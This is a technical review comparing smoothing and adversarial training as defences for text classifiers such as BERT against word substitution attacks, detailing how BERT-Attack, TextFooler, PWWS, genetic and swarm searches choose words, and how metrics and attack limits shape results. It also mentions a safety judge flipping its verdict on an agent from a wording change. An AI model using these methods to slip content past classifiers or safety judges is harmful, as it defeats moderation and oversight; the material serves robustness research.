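# Defending text classifiers against word substitution attacks: smoothing and adversarial training compared

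## Word substitution attacks, and what it means for a classifier to be robust

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A word substitution attack replaces a few words so that the classifier gives the wrong label, even though a human reader would see the same meaning. Two kinds of defence are smoothing, which makes the classifier's output vary less when a word changes, and adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered texts. Any comparison between them depends on how one measures robustness, because a classifier can withstand one attack and fail against another.

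Such classifiers help to moderate content. *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization* (2023) describes one for abusive comments, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) names spam detection as a task with real adversaries. Developers also use them to filter what language models produce, where a verdict can also depend on wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a language model that judged the conduct of an AI agent changed its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" when the policy it applied used "is prohibited from" instead of "must not".

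### From words to a label

In many of the experiments, the victim model (the classifier under attack) is a version of BERT, the language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT splits a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, breaking rare words into several shorter pieces, and places a special classification marker in front of the text. Each piece receives an embedding, a vector that represents a word or word piece. BERT adds to this a vector for the piece's position and another for the segment of text it belongs to. A stack of layers (12 in the smaller version) then mixes these vectors, so that each one depends on the pieces around it.

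For classification only the marker's final vector, $C$, matters. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row per label, which yields one score $s_j$ for each label $j$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

and the label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, $f(x)$.

Replacing a word changes one or more of the input embeddings, which shifts the score for each label. The predicted label flips if another label's score becomes the highest. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure that two synonyms affect the scores equally. Jia and colleagues give the example of a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than", which their classifier labelled negative. When "found" was replaced with "discovered", the classifier labelled the review positive. Substitutions can also flip confident predictions.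 In 92% of the cases where an attack fooled their normally trained network, the network had put more than 70% confidence in the correct label before the attack.

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) report that their attack, TextFooler, cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, from 90.9% to 13.6% while replacing only about 6% of the words on average. They counted an altered text as valid if the classifier's label changed and a computed similarity to the original stayed above a threshold. The aim behind the threshold was stricter. People should still give the text the same label and see the same meaning in it, and it should read as natural, grammatical English. Attacks often fall short of that aim. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reprints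 a review in which an attack called BAE replaced "tears" with "greed".

### Counting the variants of one review

Take an invented review: "A charming film with a clever script and a fine cast." Suppose an attacker may replace three of its words:

| Original word | Allowed replacements | Choices, original included |
|---|---|---|
| charming | delightful, lovely | 3 |
| clever | smart, witty, sharp | 4 |
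| fine | good, strong | 3 |

The choices are independent, so there are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 versions of the review, including the original. Seven differ from the original in one word, 16 in two and 12 in all three.

Combinations of substitutions matter because small shifts in the score can add up. Suppose the classifier's score for "positive" exceeds its score for "negative" by 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% probability of "positive". If "lovely" and "sharp" each reduce that margin by 0.5, either word alone lowers the probability to 57%, and the review is still labeled positive. If the effects add, using both words lowers it to 45% and changes the label to negative.

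With 36 versions, one can try them all. But the number of versions multiplies with each replaceable word, so a text with 33 such words and eight substitutes for each has more than $10^{31}$ versions. Jia and colleagues put the number at about $10^{31}$ for the median IMDB review and $10^{271}$ for the largest.

### Robustness as a condition on every allowed text

A definition of robustness has to fix in advance which replacements count. For each position $i$ in a text $x$, let $S(x,i)$ be the set of words allowed there, including the original word. Jia and colleagues define the allowed texts as everything one can build by picking one word from each set:

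$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every position } i\}.$$

A classifier is robust at a text $x$ with correct label $y$ if

$$f(\tilde{x}) = y \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x).$$

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) states the same condition. Since $B(x)$ contains $x$, a text that the classifier gets wrong before any substitution cannot count as robust.

Whether a classifier meets this condition depends on $S$ and on any other limits placed on the attack. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the candidate set (the replacement words an attack may try for one word) held at most eight near neighbours in an embedding space built to keep antonyms apart, excluding any that made the text much less probable under a language model. They fixed these sets relative to the original text, so an attacker could not move from a synonym to a synonym of that synonym.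 Many studies also cap the share of words that may change (a word budget), which makes $B(x)$ smaller.

Giving all interchangeable words the same embedding would stop swaps from having any effect, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues linked each word to its possible substitutes, those words to their own substitutes, and so on. Of a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that cannot tell these words apart is of no use for reviews, so defences have to reduce the effect of a swap without erasing the differences between words.

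### Smoothing and adversarial training

Researchers use "smoothing" for operations on different parts of the system. Architectural smoothing changes the network's own computation, for instance in its attention layers, which mix information between words, or in its hidden states, the intermediate vectors it computes. It aims to make the scores change less when an embedding shifts. A related method keeps the architecture unchanged and adds a penalty during training. Bouri and colleagues penalise upper bounds on the first and second derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input, which limits both the layer's sensitivity and how quickly that sensitivity can change.

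Smoothing the training targets changes the probabilities the network is trained to predict. A positive review normally has a target of 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Smoothing might change these to 0.9 and 0.1, so training pushes the network's scores less strongly toward extremes.

Randomised smoothing changes how the classifier makes a prediction. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and then averages the scores or takes a vote. The random changes overwrite or hide the attacker's words in some copies, so a single replacement has less influence on the result. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, used 100 copies for each short news text and 16 for each film review.

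Adversarial training instead exposes the classifier to inputs altered to raise its loss, the quantity that training tries to lower and that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. Li and colleagues give the standard form as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big) \right].$$

$X$ stands for the embeddings of the text, $\delta$ for a shift of those embeddings of size at most $\epsilon$, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss. The inner part searches for the most harmful shift, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low under that shift. Other versions replace words instead of shifting embeddings. In practice the inner search is approximate, so the classifier learns from whatever alterations the search finds.

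### The metrics

Five measures recur throughout the literature, though papers do not always use the same names for them.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still labels correctly after a given attack has tried to change them. A text it got wrong from the start counts as an error.
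- Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts, all of them correct beforehand, on which the attack produces a wrong label.
- Robust accuracy is the share of test texts at which the classifier is robust in the sense defined above.
- Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which someone has a proof, called a certificate, that no allowed substitution changes the correct label.

When clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are measured on the same texts, the attack success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Li and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on IMDB falls from 92.1% to 5.8% under BERT-Attack, which takes replacement words from a masked language model (a model trained to fill in hidden words from context). The formula gives (92.1 − 5.8) / 92.1, or 93.7%. This matches the success rate they report, even though they measured clean accuracy on the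 full test set and ran the attack on a random sample of 1,000 texts.

Some papers compute accuracy under attack only over texts that were classified correctly before the attack, and this can change a ranking. Bouri and colleagues do so, and report 79.4% clean accuracy and 92.3% "accuracy under attack" for a convolutional network trained on IMDB with their new method. That network therefore classifies about 73% of all texts correctly under attack. Their earlier method, which limits only first derivatives, has 90.2% clean accuracy and 84.3% under the same attack, or about 76% of all texts. The new method is eight points ahead on the paper's measure but about three points behind on the common measure, which counts all texts.

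### Certified, robust and attacked accuracy

We want to know a classifier's robust accuracy, but for texts of ordinary length nobody can compute it by trying every combination of substitutions. We can, however, measure a lower and an upper bound on it.

Consider one test text $x$ with correct label $y$, and an attack that produces only texts in $B(x)$. If a certificate exists for $x$, then every text in $B(x)$ receives the label $y$, so the classifier is robust at $x$. If the classifier is robust at $x$, then whatever the attack produces also receives the label $y$, so the attack fails. Every certified text is therefore a robust text, and every robust text survives the attack. Counting over the same test set gives

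$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Neither step works in reverse. A text may be robust even though the method of proof is too coarse to show it. A text may also survive an attack that never tried the harmful combination. In the invented review, an attacker who changed only one word at a time would test seven variants, find no flip, and miss the one caused by "lovely" and "sharp" together. Running several attacks and counting only the texts that survive all of them lowers the upper bound, but it remains an upper bound because untried combinations may still flip some of those texts.

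The closer the two bounds are, the more precisely they determine robust accuracy. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network for certified robustness and tested it on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Its certified accuracy was 74.2%, and its accuracy under a genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts, was 75.0%. Its robust accuracy on those reviews therefore lies within a range of 0.8 points. The same architecture trained on randomly altered reviews reached 35.2% under the attack and 0.3% certified, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

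The inequality also requires that the attack and the certificate use the same set of allowed texts. Singh and colleagues ran three attacks on one BERT classifier of film reviews with 84.2% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% under A2T, 36.5% under BAE and 19.5% under their own genetic attack. But their attack changed about 21% of the words, compared with 12% and 14% for the other two, so part of the difference comes from looser rules rather than a better search.

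A figure that a paper calls "certified" also may not be a lower bound. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a set of questions from Yahoo, but this is the network's accuracy under one attack, again measured only on texts it had classified correctly beforehand. They prove a bound on how far the output can move, but their results table doesn't show for how many texts that bound guarantees that the label won't change.

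For short texts, one can check an attack's estimate of robustness by testing every allowed variant. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, using single sentences from film reviews. They allowed up to three synonym swaps, which gave at most 5,136 variants per sentence, and compared the result of the exhaustive test with accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose its changes. They repeated the comparison with up to three typing errors instead of synonyms, where a sentence can have over 1.4 million variants.

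| Training | Synonyms: under HotFlip | Synonyms: every variant | Typos: under HotFlip | Typos: every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.3% | 69.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random alterations | 72.7% | 71.6% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 76.8% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With certificates in view | 77.2% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

With synonyms, accuracy under the HotFlip attack was within about two points of the true robust accuracy. With typos, adversarial training had the highest accuracy under HotFlip, 74.9%, but the classifier was robust on only 25.8% of sentences. This 49-point gap is nearly twice that of the normally trained network, which suggests that the classifier had learned to withstand HotFlip's particular choices more than typos in general. Even among synonyms, HotFlip missed simple cases. One sentence praised a romp "that hollywood too rarely provides",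 and changing "provides" to "gives" turned the label negative. The typo results are the more worrying precedent for longer texts, because a median IMDB review has about $10^{25}$ times as many variants as the largest typo set that Huang and colleagues searched.

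## How BERT-Attack and related attacks choose which words to change

An attack can test only a tiny share of a text's allowed versions, so it needs a source of plausible replacements and a rule for which ones to try first. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to find words that make another copy misclassify the text.

### BERT-Attack step by step

The attack begins by finding the words that matter most to the victim model. It hides each word in turn behind BERT's symbol for a missing word and records how far the score for the correct label falls. If $o_y(x)$ is the score for the correct label $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ hidden, the importance of that word is

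$$I_i = o_y(x) - o_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

The attack sorts the words by importance and keeps only a fixed share from the top of the list.

The attack takes replacements from a masked language model, in this case a BERT not trained on the classification task. The model processes the whole text once and outputs, for every position, a probability for each word piece in its vocabulary. The $K$ most probable pieces form the candidate set. The word to be replaced stays visible to the model. Li, Ma and colleagues give the example "I like the cat": if "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well, whereas leaving "cat" in place favours candidates with a similar meaning. Leaving the word visible also saves time, because one pass serves every position. The attack then discards stop words (very common words such as "the"). For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, which masked language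 models do not reliably separate from synonyms.

BERT-Attack does more work on words that BERT splits into pieces. Each piece has $K$ candidates, so a word of $t$ pieces has $K^t$ combinations. The masked language model scores how natural each combination is, and the best $K$ become the candidates for the word. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, run BERT-Attack with $K = 48$, which gives 110,592 combinations for a word of three pieces. This scoring takes time, but query counts don't include it because it doesn't involve the victim model. The code of TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, includes a warning that its version of BERT-Attack is "super slow" and a suggestion to use a smaller candidate set.

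The attack now replaces the most important word with each candidate in turn and queries the victim model. If a candidate flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next most important word. This search is greedy because it picks the best candidate at each word and never revisits earlier choices.

Li, Ma and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler and an earlier genetic attack. The table gives the accuracy of BERT classifiers under each attack, with the average number of queries per text in brackets. The Yelp dataset contains business reviews, and AG News contains short news texts.

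| Dataset | Clean accuracy | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% (454) | 13.6% (1,134) | 45.7% (6,493) |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% (273) | 6.6% (743) | 31.0% (6,137) |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% (213) | 12.5% (357) | 51% (3,495) |

These were strong results in 2020, but they do not show which part of the attack produced them, because the three attacks differ in both their candidate substitutes and their search methods. The genetic attack's IMDB figure is also based on only 50 texts.

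Some of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing as the originals. Three people labelled 100 original and 100 altered IMDB reviews, and their majority vote was correct for 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the vote's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

### Other sources of replacements

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, also works greedily through a ranked list, but it measures a word's importance by deleting it instead of masking it. Candidate replacements come from the word's 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space tuned to bring synonyms together. Each must have a cosine similarity to the word above 0.7 and the same part of speech. The altered text must also be close enough to the text before the swap, as measured by a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into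 one vector. If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

The sentence check removes some odd choices. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the full attack replaced "place" with "spot", while a version without the check used "mise". Removing the check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, from 11.5% to 6.2%, so part of the success of the version without it came from worse substitutions. Even the full attack makes mistakes, because an embedding neighbour may match the wrong sense of a word. For example, it replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

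Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words and their relations. Their attack, PWWS, also swaps the names of people, places and organisations for names of the same type that are common in texts with other labels. Such a swap usually preserves grammar, though it can change the facts. Before altering anything, PWWS finds the best replacement for each word and the drop in probability $\Delta P_i$ that this replacement causes. It also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, the drop when an "unknown" symbol stands in for the word. It then makes the replacements in descending order of

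$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \, \Delta P_i.$$

A word comes early in the attack order if the classifier depends on it and a damaging replacement exists. In one IMDB review, replacing "funny" with "laughable" was enough to change the predicted label from positive to negative.

TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixes word swaps with misspellings. For each important word it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one that looks similar or sits nearby on the keyboard, and replacing the word with one of its five nearest embedding neighbours. "Foolish" can become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". The misspellings work because many classifiers treat every word outside a fixed vocabulary as the same unknown word, while people can usually still read them. A defence built only around synonyms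 does not address misspellings, so a score against TextBugger partly measures resistance to typos.

### Why a prepared synonym list can miss the replacement

Many defences rely on a list of replacements prepared in advance. This can work well against PWWS's synonym swaps, because a word has the same WordNet entries in every text and a defender can copy them. BERT-Attack's candidates depend on the whole text, so the same word can have different candidates in two reviews. In two of Li, Ma and colleagues' examples, the attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies" and "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it". "Many" fits the first sentence, but it is not a synonym of "some".

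Gaps also appear because dictionaries are incomplete. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, looked up "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped." WordNet had no synonym. HowNet, a database that describes each sense of a word by its basic units of meaning, had more than 60 substitutes, including "cheese", "cake" and "pizza". On IMDB, HowNet gave an average of 13.9 substitutes per word, compared with 3.6 for WordNet.

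Let $S_D(w)$ be the defender's list for a word $w$, and $S_A(x,i)$ the attacker's candidate set at position $i$ of text $x$. A guarantee that covers every combination from the defender's lists applies to the attack only if

$$S_A(x,i) \subseteq S_D(x_i) \quad \text{for every position } i.$$

If BERT-Attack can propose even one word outside the defender's list, certified accuracy is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy under the attack. The defender could add every word that a masked language model might propose in some context, but the lists would become very long and would soon include words with different or opposite meanings. Candidates outside the list also don't always expose a weakness. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their replacements are antonyms or unrelated words, and a classifier may be right to change its label when it sees one.

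*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also used BERT to propose words, but hid part of the text first. The proposals therefore depend only on the context, which probably explains why the attack replaced "tears" with "greed".

### The cost of greedy search

For a text of $L$ words with $K$ candidates each, BERT-Attack needs one query for the original text and $L$ queries to rank the words. It then needs up to $K$ queries at each word it visits. If it visits $m$ words, the total number of queries $Q$ satisfies

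$$Q \le 1 + L + Km.$$

In the worst case it visits every word, so $m = L$ and the bound becomes $1 + L(K+1)$, or roughly $KL$ when $K$ is large. For a review of 215 words, the IMDB average, and $K = 48$, this gives 10,536 queries. The measured average was only 454, because the label usually flips early. Ranking accounts for about 216 of those, and the remaining 238 are about enough to test 48 candidates at each of five words. PWWS saves less by stopping early because it tests every candidate for every word before making its first change.

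Ranking matters most when the attack may change only a few words. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random order but kept the share of changed words the same, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) instead let a random-order attack continue through the whole text. With WordNet candidates on Yelp, random order succeeded on 53.9% of texts and deletion-based ranking on 54.3%, but random order changed 11.2% of the words, compared with 9.4%. With HowNet candidates, random order succeeded on 72.3% of texts and deletion-based ranking on 91.9%.

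### Changes that work only together

Greedy search can miss combinations whose parts look useless on their own. Take the invented review from earlier, "A charming film with a clever script and a fine cast", and suppose a different classifier gives these margins between the scores for "positive" and "negative":

| Version | Margin |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 |
| "smart" for "clever" | 0.6 |
| "sharp" for "clever" | 0.9 |
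| "strong" for "fine" | 0.7 |
| "good" for "fine" | 0.9 |
| "smart" and "strong" | 0.5 |
| "sharp" and "good" | −0.2 |

A greedy attack that replaces "clever" first chooses "smart", because that word lowers the margin the most. It then tests the replacements for "fine" with "smart" already in place and keeps "strong". If no replacement for "charming" lowers the margin by more than 0.1, the attack ends with a margin of 0.4 and fails. It never tests "sharp" and "good" together, although that combination would flip the label.

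Beam search reduces this risk by keeping $b$ altered texts after each round and extending all of them. In the example, the versions with "sharp" and "good" are the two worst of the seven one-word versions, so the beam needs a width of at least six to find the pair. Beam search also takes more queries. Without a ranking, each round tests every candidate at every unchanged word, which takes up to $KL$ queries in the first round, $K(L-1)$ in the second and so on. The total for a single path is at most $KL(L+1)/2$, and a beam of width $b$ multiplies this by up to $b$.

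Genetic attacks choose words partly at random. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proposed the version used in many comparisons. In Yoo and colleagues' implementation, the attack starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word changed. In every generation it selects pairs of parents, favouring those closest to a wrong label, and forms a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It then picks a random word in the child and gives it the most damaging replacement. A child can inherit "sharp" from one parent and "good" from the other, although both parents in this example are less likely to be selected. Some later versions instead cut both parents at one point and join a part from each, according to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021).

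The particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues also maintains 60 altered texts. It records the best version of each text so far and the best version found across all of them. In every round, it randomly replaces some of each text's words with words from these two versions. The replacements come mostly from the text's own best version early on and from the shared best later, so the search starts broad and then narrows. Random mutations introduce new words, less often in texts that already differ a lot from the original.

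Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods using the same candidates and constraints for each. The table shows attack success rates against BERT with WordNet candidates, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search method | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.3% (238) | 54.0% (40) |
| Greedy, all words tested each round | 63.2% (1,480) | 59.4% (69) |
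| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% (9,674) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic | 62.1% (8,257) | 65.6% (1,063) |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% (28,971) | 65.4% (2,078) |

On Yelp, swarm search fooled the classifier about 21 percentage points more often than ranked greedy search, but it used over 100 times as many queries. A robustness estimate based on greedy search alone would have been far too high. The genetic attack is hard to recommend because it beat beam search in only one of 15 comparisons and usually needed more queries. Beam search also changed the fewest words.

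The choice of candidate words can affect an attack's success as much as the search method. On SST-2, another set of film review sentences, Zang and colleagues' attacks on BERT using WordNet succeeded 64.6% of the time with greedy search and 80.9% with swarm search. Switching to HowNet raised the swarm search's success rate to 91.2%. But human annotators gave the original label to only 72% of the sentences altered by the swarm search with HowNet, compared with 90% of unaltered sentences.

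Search time also limits which attacks a defender can use to produce training texts. Li, Ma and colleagues measured 16 seconds per IMDB review for BERT-Attack and 2,582 seconds for the genetic attack. At those speeds, altering all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take under five days with BERT-Attack and about two years with the genetic attack.

### What the attacker must be able to see

BERT-Attack, TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic and swarm attacks are all score-based, meaning they need a score or probability for each label but not the network's weights.

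Gradient-based attacks do need the weights. With them, one backward pass through the network shows how sensitive the score is to every embedding at once, which replaces the $L$ ranking queries. If $e$ is a word's embedding and $e'$ that of its replacement, the estimated change in the score $F$ is

$$\Delta F \approx (e' - e) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e}.$$

This approximation is reliable only for small steps, and the embeddings of two words can lie far apart, so access to gradients does not guarantee a stronger attack. On Yelp with HowNet candidates, Yoo and colleagues' greedy attack had a success rate of 77.6% with gradient ranking, using 189 queries, and 91.9% with deletion ranking, using 364. TextBugger has both a gradient-based and a score-based version. The score-based version saves queries by first classifying each sentence separately, then looking for important words only in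 sentences that receive the same label as the whole text.

A label-only attack gets less feedback, since most substitutions leave the predicted label unchanged. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) avoids this problem by first picking 30% of the positions at random and inserting random synonyms until the label flips. It then restores original words one at a time, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original in meaning, and stops before the correct label returns. Finally, a genetic search improves the remaining substitutions.

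An attacker who cannot query the victim model can prepare texts against another model and hope that they also fool the victim. Zang and colleagues' swarm attack succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB texts when it could query BERT. But when they built the texts against a different network, BERT still classified 75.8% of them correctly.

These differences affect how to interpret a defence's results. A defence that hides scores or makes them less informative can slow a score-based search without changing any predicted label. The texts that fool the classifier still exist, and an attack that doesn't rely on scores may find them.

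### Faster and broader search since 2025

Recent work has reduced the number of queries, mostly by using fewer to rank words. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes a method that first removes whole sentences to find the one that matters most, then tests single words within it. In a text of ten 20-word sentences, finding the first important word takes about 30 queries instead of 200.

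The measured reductions in queries are smaller, because most attacks must change several words and still have to test replacements. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the best variant cut the average number of queries on IMDB by 15%, from 425 with ordinary greedy selection to 362. Its success rate was 98% instead of 99%, and it changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. Against the language model GPT-2, the reduction reached 28%, but against Llama 3 the sentence-based variants needed slightly more queries than greedy selection.

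Enhos and colleagues moved most of the search to a preparation phase. They took 200 frequent words from IMDB, repeatedly attacked 100 reviews containing each word, and recorded which substitutions flipped the label. They scored each substitution by how much it lowered the model's confidence, how often it worked and how well it preserved meaning. The attack keeps separate lists for positive and negative reviews, since a swap such as "brilliant" to "brainy" may work in only one direction. With these lists, the attack needed an average of 27.5 queries per text, 30% fewer than its closest competitor, and succeeded 99.7% of the time. This count excludes the queries used in preparation, so the gain is much smaller for someone who attacks only a few reviews.

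Singh and colleagues' 2026 genetic attack, by contrast, uses more queries to get more texts misclassified. It chooses words at random instead of ranking them, and finds replacements by estimating an embedding for each chosen position from up to four words on either side. On AG News, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, compared with 81.6% under BAE. It used 218 queries per text and changed 12.3% of the words, while BAE used 123 queries and changed 7.3%. It places no limits on part of speech or similarity in meaning, so looser rules may again account for part of the gain.

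## How strong the attacker is allowed to be

An attack's success depends on the rules it has to follow as well as on how it searches. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, varied both in attacks on a BERT classifier of single sentences from film reviews. Under TextFooler's usual rules, greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts and genetic search on 95.0%. Under stricter rules about meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 10.6% and 12.0%. Tightening the rules lowered the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, far more than the difference of at most four points between the two searches.

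Four limits largely determine how strong the attacker is: the number of candidate substitutes for each word, the number of words the attacker may change, how similar the altered text must be to the original, and the number of queries allowed to the classifier. Results also depend on whether the defender knows the attacker's synonym list.

### The limits in one benchmark

Li and colleagues set the same four limits on every attack in their 2021 benchmark, TextDefender. The table applies these limits to texts of average length.

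| Limit | AG News (44 words) | IMDB (208 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word, $K$ | 50 | 50 |
| Word budget | 30%, about 13 words | 10%, about 21 words |
| Similarity to the original | at least 0.84 | at least 0.84 |
| Query budget, $K \times L$ | 2,200 | 10,400 |

To choose the candidate set size $K$, they ran five greedy attacks on an undefended BERT classifier with different values of $K$, keeping the word budget for AG News at 30%. Accuracy under attack fell as $K$ grew, but by less with each increase, and it barely changed beyond $K = 50$. They chose the word budgets the same way, varying the budget and holding the other settings fixed.

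This procedure finds the point where extra candidates stop helping a greedy attack, but it does not test whether the fiftieth candidate still means the same as the original word. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets lower the quality of the altered texts. To see what such sets contain, Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News texts, generated 30 candidates for each, and looked them up in WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind of candidate.

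| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Other forms of the word | Antonyms | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |

WordNet misses many acceptable replacements, and nobody rated the words in the last column. Even so, the sets contain so few synonyms that increasing the candidates from 30 to 50 probably adds mostly unrelated words. For "Team", the embedding neighbours included "Squad" and "Group", but also "Appliance" and "Chore".

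The word budget has a large effect on how many texts the attacker can reach. If every word has $K$ candidates and the attacker may change a share $\rho$ of $L$ words, the number of possible texts is

$$N = \sum_{m=0}^{\lfloor \rho L \rfloor} \binom{L}{m} K^m.$$

For an average AG News text this is about $6 \times 10^{32}$, before the similarity check removes any. Li and colleagues note that most attacks have no word budget and sometimes change every word in a text. They added a budget partly because defences could hardly withstand attacks without one.

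The query budget rarely stops a greedy attack. The earlier bound of $1 + L + Km$ is 695 queries for 13 words of an average AG News text and 1,259 for 21 words of an average IMDB review. The attack can visit more words than it changes, because it skips a word when no replacement lowers the correct label's score. Against undefended BERT, the benchmark's three attacks averaged 317 to 339 queries on AG News and 412 to 488 on IMDB. The highest average against any defence was 2,372, less than a quarter of the budget for an average review.

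The query limit matters a great deal for slower searches. Li and colleagues tried the genetic and particle swarm attacks but left them out because they were slow and weak within the budget. They argued for a limit because, in their view, almost no model stays accurate against an attacker who can send a massive number of queries. The limit is a sensible way to keep the benchmark practical to run and its scores above zero, but a determined attacker may not stop at 2,200 queries, so the scores measure resistance to a fairly short search.

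### What a similarity threshold measures

The benchmark took its threshold of 0.84 from TextFooler. TextFooler's own value of 0.841 refers to angular similarity, which relates to the cosine $c$ between the vectors of the two texts by

$$\text{angular similarity} = 1 - \frac{\arccos c}{\pi}.$$

An angular similarity of 0.841 corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. Li and colleagues describe their measure as a cosine, so if they set the cosine threshold at 0.84, their rule was looser than TextFooler's.

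Which two texts the attack compares matters more. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, report that the TextFooler code they used compared each new version with the one just before it, so a text could drift far from the original in small steps that each passed the check. When they kept the same thresholds but compared every version with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original, so different studies may have used different versions under the same name.

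Hauser and colleagues then tightened the thresholds step by step. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against an ordinary BERT classifier, with both similarities measured as cosines.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum similarity to original text | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
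| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Morris and colleagues asked people which changes preserved meaning and used the answers to set the thresholds at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker. Their attack, TFAdjusted, succeeded on 13.9% of IMDB texts and 5.3% of Yelp texts, compared with 85.0% and 93.2% for TextFooler. They then removed one rule at a time. Removing the grammar checker hardly changed the success rate. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0% on IMDB and 22.9% on Yelp, and removing the word threshold raised it to 87.1% and 74.6%. A paper that reports only its sentence threshold therefore omits the rule that restricted this attack most.

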